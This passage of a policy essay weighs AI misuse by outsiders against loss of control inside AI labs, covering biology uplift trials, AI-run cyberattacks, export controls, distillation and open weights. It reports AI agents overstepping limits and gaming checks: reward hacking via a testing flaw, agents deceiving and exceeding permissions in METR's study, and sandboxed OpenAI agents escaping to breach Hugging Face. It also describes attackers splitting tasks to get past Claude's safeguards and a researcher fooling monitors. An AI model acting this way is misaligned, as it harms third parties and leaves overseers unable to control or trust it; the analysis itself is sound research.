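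Participants also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into a single project, so a real attacker would face more obstacles than they did. But a real attacker could work for longer than eight weeks and study at home, which the rules forbade, and could now use much better models.

The same statistical model puts the gain for the whole core sequence at only about 1.3-fold, although that estimate is also very uncertain. If the three core tasks were independent, a 1.4-fold gain on each would make finishing all three nearly three times as likely. The gain was probably smaller than that because AI helped least where the novices needed it most. The AI models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but in DNA assembly they often made mistakes that a novice could not spot. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that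 some of what they lacked was easier to learn by watching than by reading.

### Why developers' tests can give a different answer

Novices gain much more when the task is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, another trial published in February 2026, compared novices with and without AI on biology questions and coding problems. In that trial, AI roughly quadrupled their odds of a correct answer and raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. On one test of virology knowledge, the average score rose from 5 percent to 28 percent.

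Developers' own evaluations often use tests of this kind or ask experts to plan a project on paper, and the results can be alarming. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In a 2026 Anthropic test, biologists with doctorates averaged 0.64 out of 1 on written protocols when they had an AI model and 0.37 when they had only the internet, but even the best plans were not fully workable. Anthropic also says that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user do dangerous biology, but that it can no longer give this assurance about its current models.

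Some of the disagreement comes from different burdens of proof. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Researchers might find no significant uplift from the same models in a laboratory trial without contradicting the companies, because a small trial can't confirm a modest effect.

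The two methods also measure different things. Experts write most benchmark questions in technical language, so a high score shows what a model can tell someone who knows what to ask. A novice may ask the wrong question or believe a wrong answer. In Active Site's trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and people who used AI more did not do better at cell culture. Better training in how to use AI might have improved their results, so the trial may understate what a determined novice could achieve.

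Novices may also be the wrong people to study. A trained biologist can check a model's answers and already has much of the hands-on skill, so a smaller uplift might be enough to make that person dangerous. The published laboratory trials have recruited novices, so they don't measure how much a model helps trained biologists.

The misuse Anthropic has recorded fits the worry about trained people better than the worry about amateurs. The company describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for biology that could support weapons development. Most were on state-backed projects, and all hid their location to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions. In one case, a customer of an illicit reseller had Claude draft an entire grant application for work on dangerous viruses in about an hour. In another, the safeguards confined a researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the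 company judged the help mainly clerical. Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. A rule aimed at terrorists would probably have missed most of them, since their work had official backing.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the broadest expert assessment, is similarly cautious about biological weapons. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated members of its advisory panel. According to Inside Privacy's summary of the biological findings, AI can write laboratory instructions and help troubleshoot experiments, but how much this raises the real risk remains very uncertain because weapons are hard to produce in practice. The experts were more definite about hacking. They found that criminals were already using general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, and that underground markets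 sold ready-made AI tools to less skilled people.

### Cyberattacks in which AI did much of the work

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The human operators chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. They told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Claude then searched networks for weaknesses, broke in, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data it found.

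Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next stage. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its claims.

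The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source hacking tools, and Anthropic warned that others could copy the approach. By September 2026, the company had found criminals, a lone activist and other spies working in much the same way. In November, Google reported what it believed was the first attack that AI had run from start to finish. In *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, Otto (2026) explains that the system watched for security updates to common software, worked out which flaw each update fixed, and attacked computers that had not yet installed the update. Stolen data suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites.

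The attackers in these cases varied widely, and a rule about non-state actors would have covered only some of them.

| Attackers | What they did with AI | Would a rule about non-state actors apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group (2025) | Attacked about 30 organisations and broke into a handful | No |
| Russian-speaking operators whose methods and targets fit state espionage | Targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and Europe, and had AI rebuild their malware whenever security software detected it | No |
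| Chinese-speaking operators, including two undergraduates | Targeted about 50 organisations and searched security products for unknown flaws | Unclear, because some of the work matched state intelligence priorities |
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters criminal group | In one operation, took login tokens for more than 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours | Yes |
| A lone French-speaking activist | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, mostly connected with European politics | Yes |
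| Russian-speaking hackers reported by Google | Ran attacks with no human involvement during the intrusion | Unknown, because Google named no group or state |

A regime that restricted all third parties could cover Russian spies, but the protocol that Bessent described in May 2026 would not. Neither would cover the Chinese group, because China would be exempt.

Classifying attackers is also getting harder. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated operation as a sign that a state was behind it, but Anthropic says this no longer works. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic concluded that the ability to coordinate AI agents now separates high-risk from low-risk actors better than technical skill does. Google had little more than Russian-language comments in the attackers' code to suggest who they were. If two governments had to agree that an attacker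 was non-state before acting, the attack might be over before they agreed.

Reported attacks have become more common. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 177 for 2026 up to 17 November, compared with 80 for all of 2025. The number in which AI carried out part of the attack rose from 13 to 79. These are counts of published reports, so part of the increase may come from greater attention. Only 57 of the 289 incidents since 2023 were reported by two or more independent publishers.

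Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents in November. Four succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026). In an AI-assisted attack on an internet provider that Microsoft analysed, the attackers planted backdoors on three servers within 13 minutes (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers*, 2026).

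AI may also be helping attackers find new weaknesses. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, from May 2026, describes the first zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that the company believes someone developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google may have prevented this by finding it first. Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August, up from an average of eight a month in 2025, though it did not attribute all of them to AI. Automation also produces many faulty exploits. After a pair of software updates in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and most did not work.

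The attackers mostly stole data, spied or demanded money, and none of these attacks was a catastrophe. Anthropic says that the techniques in its cases were familiar, that people still chose the targets, and that automation lowers the cost of an attack while leaving the potential payoff largely unchanged. That would lead to many more attacks of a known kind, but not necessarily larger ones. Hacking would become an acute catastrophic risk only if a small group could disable something like a power grid for a long time, or many hospitals at once.

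### How many people would want to do it

Sceptics can point out that capable models have been cheap and widely available for years, and no small group is known to have used one to kill on a large scale. Most criminals want money, and spies want secrets. Even the French-speaking activist who built a search engine of stolen personal records was trying to expose political opponents. Known cyberattackers therefore include many capable people but almost none who want mass death. On this view, AI makes the easier parts of an attack even easier, but intent and practical skill remain scarce.

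Both sides can cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had money, trained scientists and a wish to kill large numbers of people, but its attempts at biological weapons still failed. Sceptics can take this as evidence of how hard the practical work is. But the case also shows that such intent exists and that a lack of skill held the group back. If AI could have corrected the cult's mistakes, the case is a reason to worry about uplift.

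The usual reply to the sceptics is that a rare motive is not much comfort if the ability to act on it becomes common. The following figures are invented, but they show why. If only one person in a million wanted to kill on this scale, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world. If one in 10,000 of them could do it today, that would be less than one person on average. If AI raised the share to one in 100, there would be 80.

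People who want to kill millions may be unusually bad at long, careful projects, so a tool that helps the average novice may help them less. That seems plausible for laboratory work, which demands patience, but it is less reassuring where AI can do the painstaking steps. AI also reduces the need for accomplices, who might have second thoughts or go to the police. The French-speaking activist, for example, acted alone in a campaign against 42 targets.

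Nobody has a good count of people with this intent, and AI companies' records won't easily provide one. Anthropic notes that users who openly state a harmful aim are often not very sophisticated, while more capable users can make each request look like ordinary science. Companies may therefore find it easiest to count the least dangerous users.

### What would show that misuse is the more urgent threat

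The most useful biological evidence would be a repeat of Active Site's trial with current models, more time and some participants who already have laboratory training. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future repeat found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. They apparently expected risk to rise less than skill, presumably because an attacker would still need materials, a means of delivery and the intent to use them. The same uplift among trained people would be more worrying because they start closer to success.

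Evidence about intent would probably have to come from failed plots. It would be a serious warning if police or AI companies caught several groups that clearly wanted to kill on a large scale and had got much further with AI than similar groups did without it. One such plot would show that the danger is real, but several in a short time would be better evidence of how common it is.

For cyberattacks, the severity of the worst cases matters more than the total number. Long failures of power, water or hospital systems caused by small groups would be much stronger evidence of catastrophic risk than another doubling in data thefts. But if states and their proxies carried out nearly all of the worst attacks, a rule about non-state actors could prevent few of them, even if it stopped many minor ones.

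Any of these findings would still have to be weighed against the chance that a failure inside a leading AI developer causes harm of similar size. The case for putting outsiders first would also be considerably weaker if trained people using the models of 2026 still gained little in laboratory work and hackers kept pursuing money and secrets.

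## What controls on third parties can achieve, and for how long

Even if outsiders are the greater danger, restricting them helps only if the restrictions work. Governments and companies tried most of the available controls in 2026. Most of these controls only delay the danger, because other developers sooner or later build or obtain similar systems. Their value therefore depends largely on how long the delay lasts and what defenders do in that time.

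### The Mythos case

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, but kept it from the public. The model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. The restriction seemed necessary to the programmer Willison (2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

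Project Glasswing let selected organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in their own products before attackers had anything similar. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) names Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco among the first partners. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by Anthropic's own researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, reports that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The flaws still have to be repaired once found, but these discoveries are probably the clearest benefit that any control on outsiders produced that year.

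In the second week of June Anthropic released Fable 5, the version with safeguards, to everyone but kept the stronger Mythos 5 under tight limits (AP, *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline*, 2026). About three days later, on the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals. Officials cited a possible jailbreak, meaning a way to get past the model's safeguards (Graylin and Rosenwasser, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, 2026). The order was the first US export control on an AI model rather than on the chips that train it.

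The order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic could not tell in real time which of its users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone. The company told reporters that applying the same standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments", according to the British broadcaster LBC. Officials had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) examined its legal basis, so outsiders could not easily judge the government's case.

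The order was oddly targeted for a measure against misuse. As written, it would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while locking out a hospital in Canada. It would also have locked out many of the people who build the models, since Graylin and Rosenwasser put the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading American laboratories at up to 70 percent.

The government soon backed down, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026). But officials still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users that month.

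Other countries had reacted by then. The day after the order, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and advertised it as something any company could download and run regardless of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese laboratory Sakana promised frontier capability without export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat all three as responses to the order. That seems right about the marketing, but Z.ai can't have trained GLM-5.2 in a day, so the model would have appeared anyway. The order mainly gave foreign customers a reason to prefer models that Washington cannot switch off. Many already preferred such models. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, on which Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2 percent of traffic in late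 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026.

### Withholding models and screening customers

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos did not bind other developers. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that by late June OpenAI had made its hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive, and that the model outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. Researchers could also find many of the same bugs without such models. Unless a law makes every developer wait, withholding a model protects people only until the least cautious competitor catches up.

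A developer can instead sell access and screen its customers. Screening applies to everyone who uses the model through the developer's servers, but customers can hide who they are, as the scientists who disguised their location from Anthropic did. Other customers don't need to hide their identity. The Atlantic Council cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely ties to China's military, but the restrictions on them did not extend to subsidiaries, so the sales were legal.

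The Atlantic Council compares this with the spyware trade, where sellers set up subsidiaries abroad whenever one country tightened its rules. It concludes that lists of named companies and countries will always be out of date, and wants developers and resellers to check who ultimately owns each customer. Such checks might work for corporations, but they would do less against a lone attacker with a stolen identity, who has no ownership chain to trace.

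Screening can also cover what customers ask and what the model answers, but its quality varies enormously. Fasano and colleagues tried simple techniques for getting past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, the model Z.ai released in August, and succeeded between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic was comparing its own product with a competitor's, and the June order arose from a worry that somebody could get past Claude's safeguards too. Still, the difference is large enough to support Chan's case for common safety guidelines.

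### Chips and distillation

Chip export controls restrict the companies that sell advanced chips and the foreign developers who want to train models on them. They do little to restrict someone who only wants to use a finished model, since that takes far less computing. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that one long attempt at a simulated attack on a corporate network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. An attacker could rent enough computing for such an attempt almost anywhere.

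Observers disagree about whether the controls at least slow Chinese developers. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions, and suspect that the pressure pushed China into building a cheaper, self-sufficient industry. But nobody knows how small the gap would be if Chinese laboratories could have bought any chip they wanted. Constantin (2026) notes in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that in July the White House accused Moonshot, the Beijing laboratory behind the Kimi models, of using banned Nvidia chips. If the accusation is true, some chips are getting past the controls, but it also suggests that Moonshot thought they were worth some risk to get.

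Developers can use distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, to catch up with less computing power of their own. The Atlantic Council reports that Anthropic told a Senate committee Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude. That averages under 1,200 exchanges per account, which an ordinary business customer might well reach, so to detect distillation on this scale, the stronger model's developer has to notice a pattern across thousands of accounts.

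In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The advisory is not binding, so the American companies still have to find and close the accounts used for distillation, as OpenAI did in June when it suspended users connected with Alibaba.

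It is hard to say how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* ("After two quiet months for Chinese models, has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face?"), argues that they don't depend on it much, because Moonshot improved its flagship model in October even though American companies had strengthened their defences against it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the new model is the earlier Kimi K3 with more training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so it would retain anything K3 had learned from American models. The defences may also have let a lot of distillation through.

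Both controls are American measures against Chinese frontier programs rather than joint measures against outsiders, so they are awkward to fit into an agreement between the two powers. Beijing is unlikely to sign a nonproliferation deal that counts its own leading laboratories among the proliferators. But without some limit on copying, a dangerous model can spread from a growing number of places.

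### Published weights and stolen weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, most other controls stop working. AISI says that the developer can no longer monitor use, ban a user, fix a safeguard or withdraw the model, and that anyone with the weights can often reverse the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Open-weight models rarely refused requests from AISI's testers. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some tasks but complied after the testers asked again a few times.

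A limit on open weights would have to bind the few developers able to train a strong model and take effect before they publish the weights. Some have started to limit themselves. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, giving only selected security partners access in the meantime. Two weeks was not enough, given what Fasano and colleagues found a month later.

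Moonshot tried to remove hacking ability from the model itself. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company noticed the model getting better at hacking during training, although nobody had set out to teach it. The ability came from security material in the general training data and from security tasks in the later stage of training, when the model practises and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed the security material and tasks but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

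Moonshot then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to take control by running code of its choice. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5 percent of these tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement. It also put K3.1 Pro slightly behind DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash, which solved 85.7 percent by Moonshot's count, Constantin reports.

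The experiment is useful because Moonshot published both figures, which developers seldom do. It suggests that filtering alone will not make an open model safe when hacking ability comes from general programming ability. A person who downloads the weights can also train the model on the missing material. Filtering might work better in biology, where dangerous knowledge may be easier to separate from what most users need, but the experiment did not test this.

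Openness has defenders besides the companies that profit from it. According to the Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued that open-source software developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, not just a few closed laboratories. This criticism is fair, since Glasswing's partners were mostly large organisations. Washington's position is unsettled. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed models for hacking risk but reportedly does not cover open ones.

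Stealing a model's weights has the same effect as publishing them, except that only the thief benefits at first. The weights are a file that can be copied. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and a model of that size stored at four bits per parameter would take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an external hard drive. A thief does not have to wait for other developers to catch up, and would get a copy without the filters that run on the developer's servers. If the model is unreleased, the thief could have it before any defender outside the company knows it exists.

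Rules protecting model weights therefore have to bind the frontier program, including its staff and the data centres it rents. A regime that exempts the leading programs could still include such rules, but intelligence services are the best-equipped thieves, and two of the strongest belong to the exempt powers. A protocol against non-state actors would not cover an American or Chinese agency that stole a model and then lost control of its copy.

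### How far behind the open models are

The time between a capability's first appearance and its appearance in an open-weight model roughly measures how long controls on access can last. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates this lag by finding the first publicly available closed model to reach an open model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

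Open models lag closed ones by longer in hacking. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October the research group Epoch AI found GLM-5.3, then the best open model for cybersecurity, to be six to seven months behind the closed models. It scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, while Mythos Preview had scored 165 in April and the best closed models had since reached 171. The closest open model was therefore still slightly weaker than Mythos Preview, although Fasano and colleagues write that such models "have now arrived" in open form. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the group's earlier estimates for general ability.

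| Estimate | What it measures | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | About 4 months on average since January |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in most of 2025 |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months |

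The estimates use different tests, so small differences between them don't mean much. The lag also depends on when it is measured. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind, and the lag grew to 93 days only because no better open model came out in the next 29 days. The choice of test may matter more. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train for a public test, on purpose or by accident, so the shorter estimates may understate the lag.

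All of these figures compare open models with closed models that customers could already use. The lag behind unreleased models is longer, because a frontier program has a model before it sells it. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. For example, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about two months before it released Fable 5. If the preview was already as capable as Fable 5, Amazon's Ergo was nearly eight months behind Anthropic in December instead of six. The lag would be even longer counted from when Anthropic first had the model, which was some time before the announcement.

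Defenders can start preparing only when they learn what is coming, so the hidden part of the lag does not help them. If an ability reaches outsiders six months after a laboratory first has it, and the laboratory says nothing for the first two, everyone else has four months to prepare.

### Using the time to adapt

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued in "Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse" (April 2025) that governments should plan around the interval before a new AI ability becomes widely affordable. The first model with a given ability is expensive to build, but the cost then falls quickly, so more and more people can afford one. Keeping the ability from all of them would require increasingly intrusive control over computers and the people who use them. Toner thinks such a policy would probably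 fail and would be authoritarian if it succeeded.

Society does, however, get advance warning, because a few well-funded developers at the frontier reach a dangerous ability before it becomes widely available. Toner calls the period in between an adaptation buffer. Society should use it to strengthen whatever the ability threatens, instead of hoping to make the buffer last forever.

Project Glasswing fits this advice quite well. Anthropic's restrictions didn't stop open models from getting close to Mythos Preview within half a year, but defenders meanwhile used it to find thousands of flaws. AISI draws a similar conclusion from its own measurements and describes open models' lag as a short window in which organisations should prepare.

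But defenders also have to repair the flaws they find, and a repair can itself help an attacker, as *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed in October. Mozilla publishes the code of security fixes for its Firefox browser before users receive the update. Much like the automated system that Google reported in November, GLM-5.3 turned these fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. A victim only had to open a web page. Every flaw found through Glasswing needs a repair, and each repair published before it reaches users gives attackers the same kind of clue.

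Software makers can respond by shortening that gap, but many organisations can't move that fast. In The Next Web, Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. The safety researcher Henry Papadatos, quoted in the same article, considers that overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

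The most serious objection to Toner's argument comes from biology, where defences can take longer to deploy than they do in software. If defenders learn of a new ability six months before outsiders get it, a software repair that takes three months arrives in time. The first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine won approval about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and most of the world waited longer for a dose. At that speed, six months' warning would leave people exposed for at least five months.

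Even this comparison overstates how much early access would help defenders in biology. A defender with early access to Mythos could look for the same flaws that an attacker would later find. A vaccine maker with early access to a model that is good at virology would still not know which virus to prepare for, so work on a specific vaccine might not begin until people were already ill. The interval would be more useful for defences that work against many diseases, such as better masks, cleaner indoor air and systems that detect outbreaks early. But equipping hospitals and public buildings takes years.

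Toner's argument still has some force here, because even if the buffer is too short for biology, controls on access may not be able to make it much longer. The buffer might also be longer in biology than in hacking, because practical laboratory work still held novices back in the one large trial, and downloading a model does not remove that obstacle. None of the lag estimates above measures biological ability, and AISI warns against applying its own to anything but hacking. It is probably sensible both to keep the most dangerous biological abilities out of open weights for as long as possible and to start on slow defences before a model makes them urgent.

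Screening DNA orders is one control that works equally well whether an attacker has an open model, a stolen model or no model at all. Companies that make synthetic DNA compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms, and check the customer if they find a match. The rule binds these suppliers, so it affects everyone who needs to get DNA from them.

An attacker can get around DNA screening by finding a supplier that does not screen, or by splitting a dangerous sequence into short pieces and ordering them from different companies. Some laboratories have machines that make DNA on site, without a supplier. AI may also help to design a sequence that works like a dangerous one but differs enough to avoid a match. Better software and a legal duty on all suppliers to screen would close some of these gaps, but a state weapons program could still make whatever it needed itself.

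### How the leaders decide what outsiders can get

Most of the powerful models that outsiders might misuse come from a frontier program, through its products, published weights, theft or distillation. A regime that exempts these programs can still require strong security, tests before publication and early warning to defenders, so an exemption in the strict sense doesn't have to defeat the aim of preventing misuse.

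If governments extend the exemption to security and release, outsiders will get whatever the least careful program releases or fails to secure. Forbidding criminals to possess a dangerous model adds little, since most countries already punish the crimes they would commit with it. The useful rules are those that bind the people who have the model first.

How quickly the leading developers release stronger models also affects what other developers release, even those who try to be careful. According to Maier, Moonshot says that its open weights should not push hacking ability beyond what already exists, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google therefore raise the level of hacking ability that Moonshot considers acceptable whenever they release a stronger model. If they had held back their best hacking models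 for another six months, Moonshot's rule would have required it to wait too, or to remove much more from K3.1 Pro before publishing it.

No such rule binds Moonshot or Z.ai, which publish some of the world's most capable open models. They are among the Chinese programs that a joint regime would most likely exempt. To keep their models from a criminal gang, the two governments would have to agree on what these companies may publish, a subject MacCarthy and Schonander would leave out of the talks.

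## Loss of control inside the most capable laboratories

If the frontier programs stopped selling and publishing models tomorrow, criminals would be limited to the models already in circulation, but the programs would still train stronger models and use them in-house. The argument against exempting these programs rests on the premise that a catastrophe could begin inside them, before the models spread. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published considerable evidence about this possibility, much of it embarrassing to them.

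### How a model learns to cheat

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and training makes whatever earned a high score more likely. The grader is often a program that checks only part of what the developer wants. If a model can pass by finding a hidden answer or tampering with the test, training reinforces that behavior too. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives an old example, in which a program playing a boat-racing game learned to hit the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race.

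More capable models find more elaborate cheats. OpenAI describes an agent that was asked to recreate a software package. It discovered an unknown flaw in the testing interface, used it to get the original program, submitted a copy and received a high reward. During one training run, an internal research model tried more and more often to find hidden files and probe the limits of the system, and training then reinforced these attempts.

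Persistence can make this worse. Developers want models that don't give up easily, but a model that keeps trying at an impossible task will eventually run out of legitimate methods.

A model can cheat without wanting power or disliking people. If it can only answer questions, its cheating is mostly a nuisance. But laboratories let models write code, run experiments and use internal systems, because broad permissions make them more useful. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents were already doing significant engineering work at AI companies early in the year. Some of that work helps build the next model.

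A failure could then grow in stages. A model that has learned to hide its shortcuts might help write the tests for its successor and leave a weakness in them. The successor could take shortcuts too and hide them better. If AI also speeds up research, a company may train several generations of models in the time it once had to examine one. At some point, agents might run copies of themselves without approval and interfere with the monitoring that would reveal them. All this could happen before the company announced anything, so outside testers and governments would not know that the models existed.

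The later stages are hypothetical, but developers take them seriously enough to assess them. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has a section on catastrophic risk from models that automate research, and METR (2026) reviewed that section.

### METR's study of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment. Each company let METR examine its most capable internal models, including their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out while it works. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored their agents.

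METR approached the question by looking for means, motive and opportunity. The agents had considerable means. When results were easy to check, they could finish software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, but they were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. As for motive, agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions in order to finish, or to look as if they had finished. Outside artificial scenarios, though, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

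A model's opportunity to escape control depends on the companies' safeguards. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes how a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing an evil Claude. The researcher could disable or fool the monitoring software with modest effort, but monitors that also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plan almost immediately. The best models of the time could not do hard tasks without writing out their reasoning, so METR concluded that these models would find it very hard to get past monitors that read it.

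METR judged that internal agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the study in late 2026.

Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said the result showed that models now have the means, motive and opportunity to start such deployments in pursuit of their own goals. This is stronger than METR's wording, which includes "plausibly", and most of the misbehaviour METR documented was done to complete an assigned task.

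METR acknowledges that any company could have withdrawn from the study without METR saying so, and that the companies could remove non-public information. It mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and did not think central, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. These limits probably made the published report more reassuring than a fully independent one would have been. But the companies could not veto the report, and METR stands by its conclusions. No Chinese developer took part, so the study covers only some of the programs that a joint US-Chinese regime would exempt.

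### The attack on Hugging Face

On 12 May, a week before METR published these findings, an OpenAI agent in a training run could not get a file it needed, so it left a note asking other agents to upload it. OpenAI had intended its agents to work separately in sandboxes without internet access, but many of them shared an internal service for downloading approved software. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. By 26 May, agents had turned the service into a message board and used a flaw in it to reach the internet, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August.

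OpenAI had several chances to stop this. An internal team noticed some of the messages and internet access in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff traced the activity to agents but let the test continue. On 4 July the agents overloaded the service and crashed it. Staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The managers responsible for detecting incidents still did not know about the board or understand what it meant. Agents had built a new board by the next day.

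The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the most its models could do. The model responsible for most of what followed was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release.

Agents reached the internet again on 8 July. They guessed that Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, might hold material about the test. They found login credentials that users had left publicly exposed, and used these and previously unknown software flaws to break into the company's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on dozens of servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained limited internal data. In the following days, agents also gained full control of a research cluster at OpenAI.

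*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and went to the police without knowing who was responsible. An OpenAI security alert on 19 July led to an investigation, and the company connected its agents to the attack the next day, 69 days after the first note.

### What the agents were trying to do

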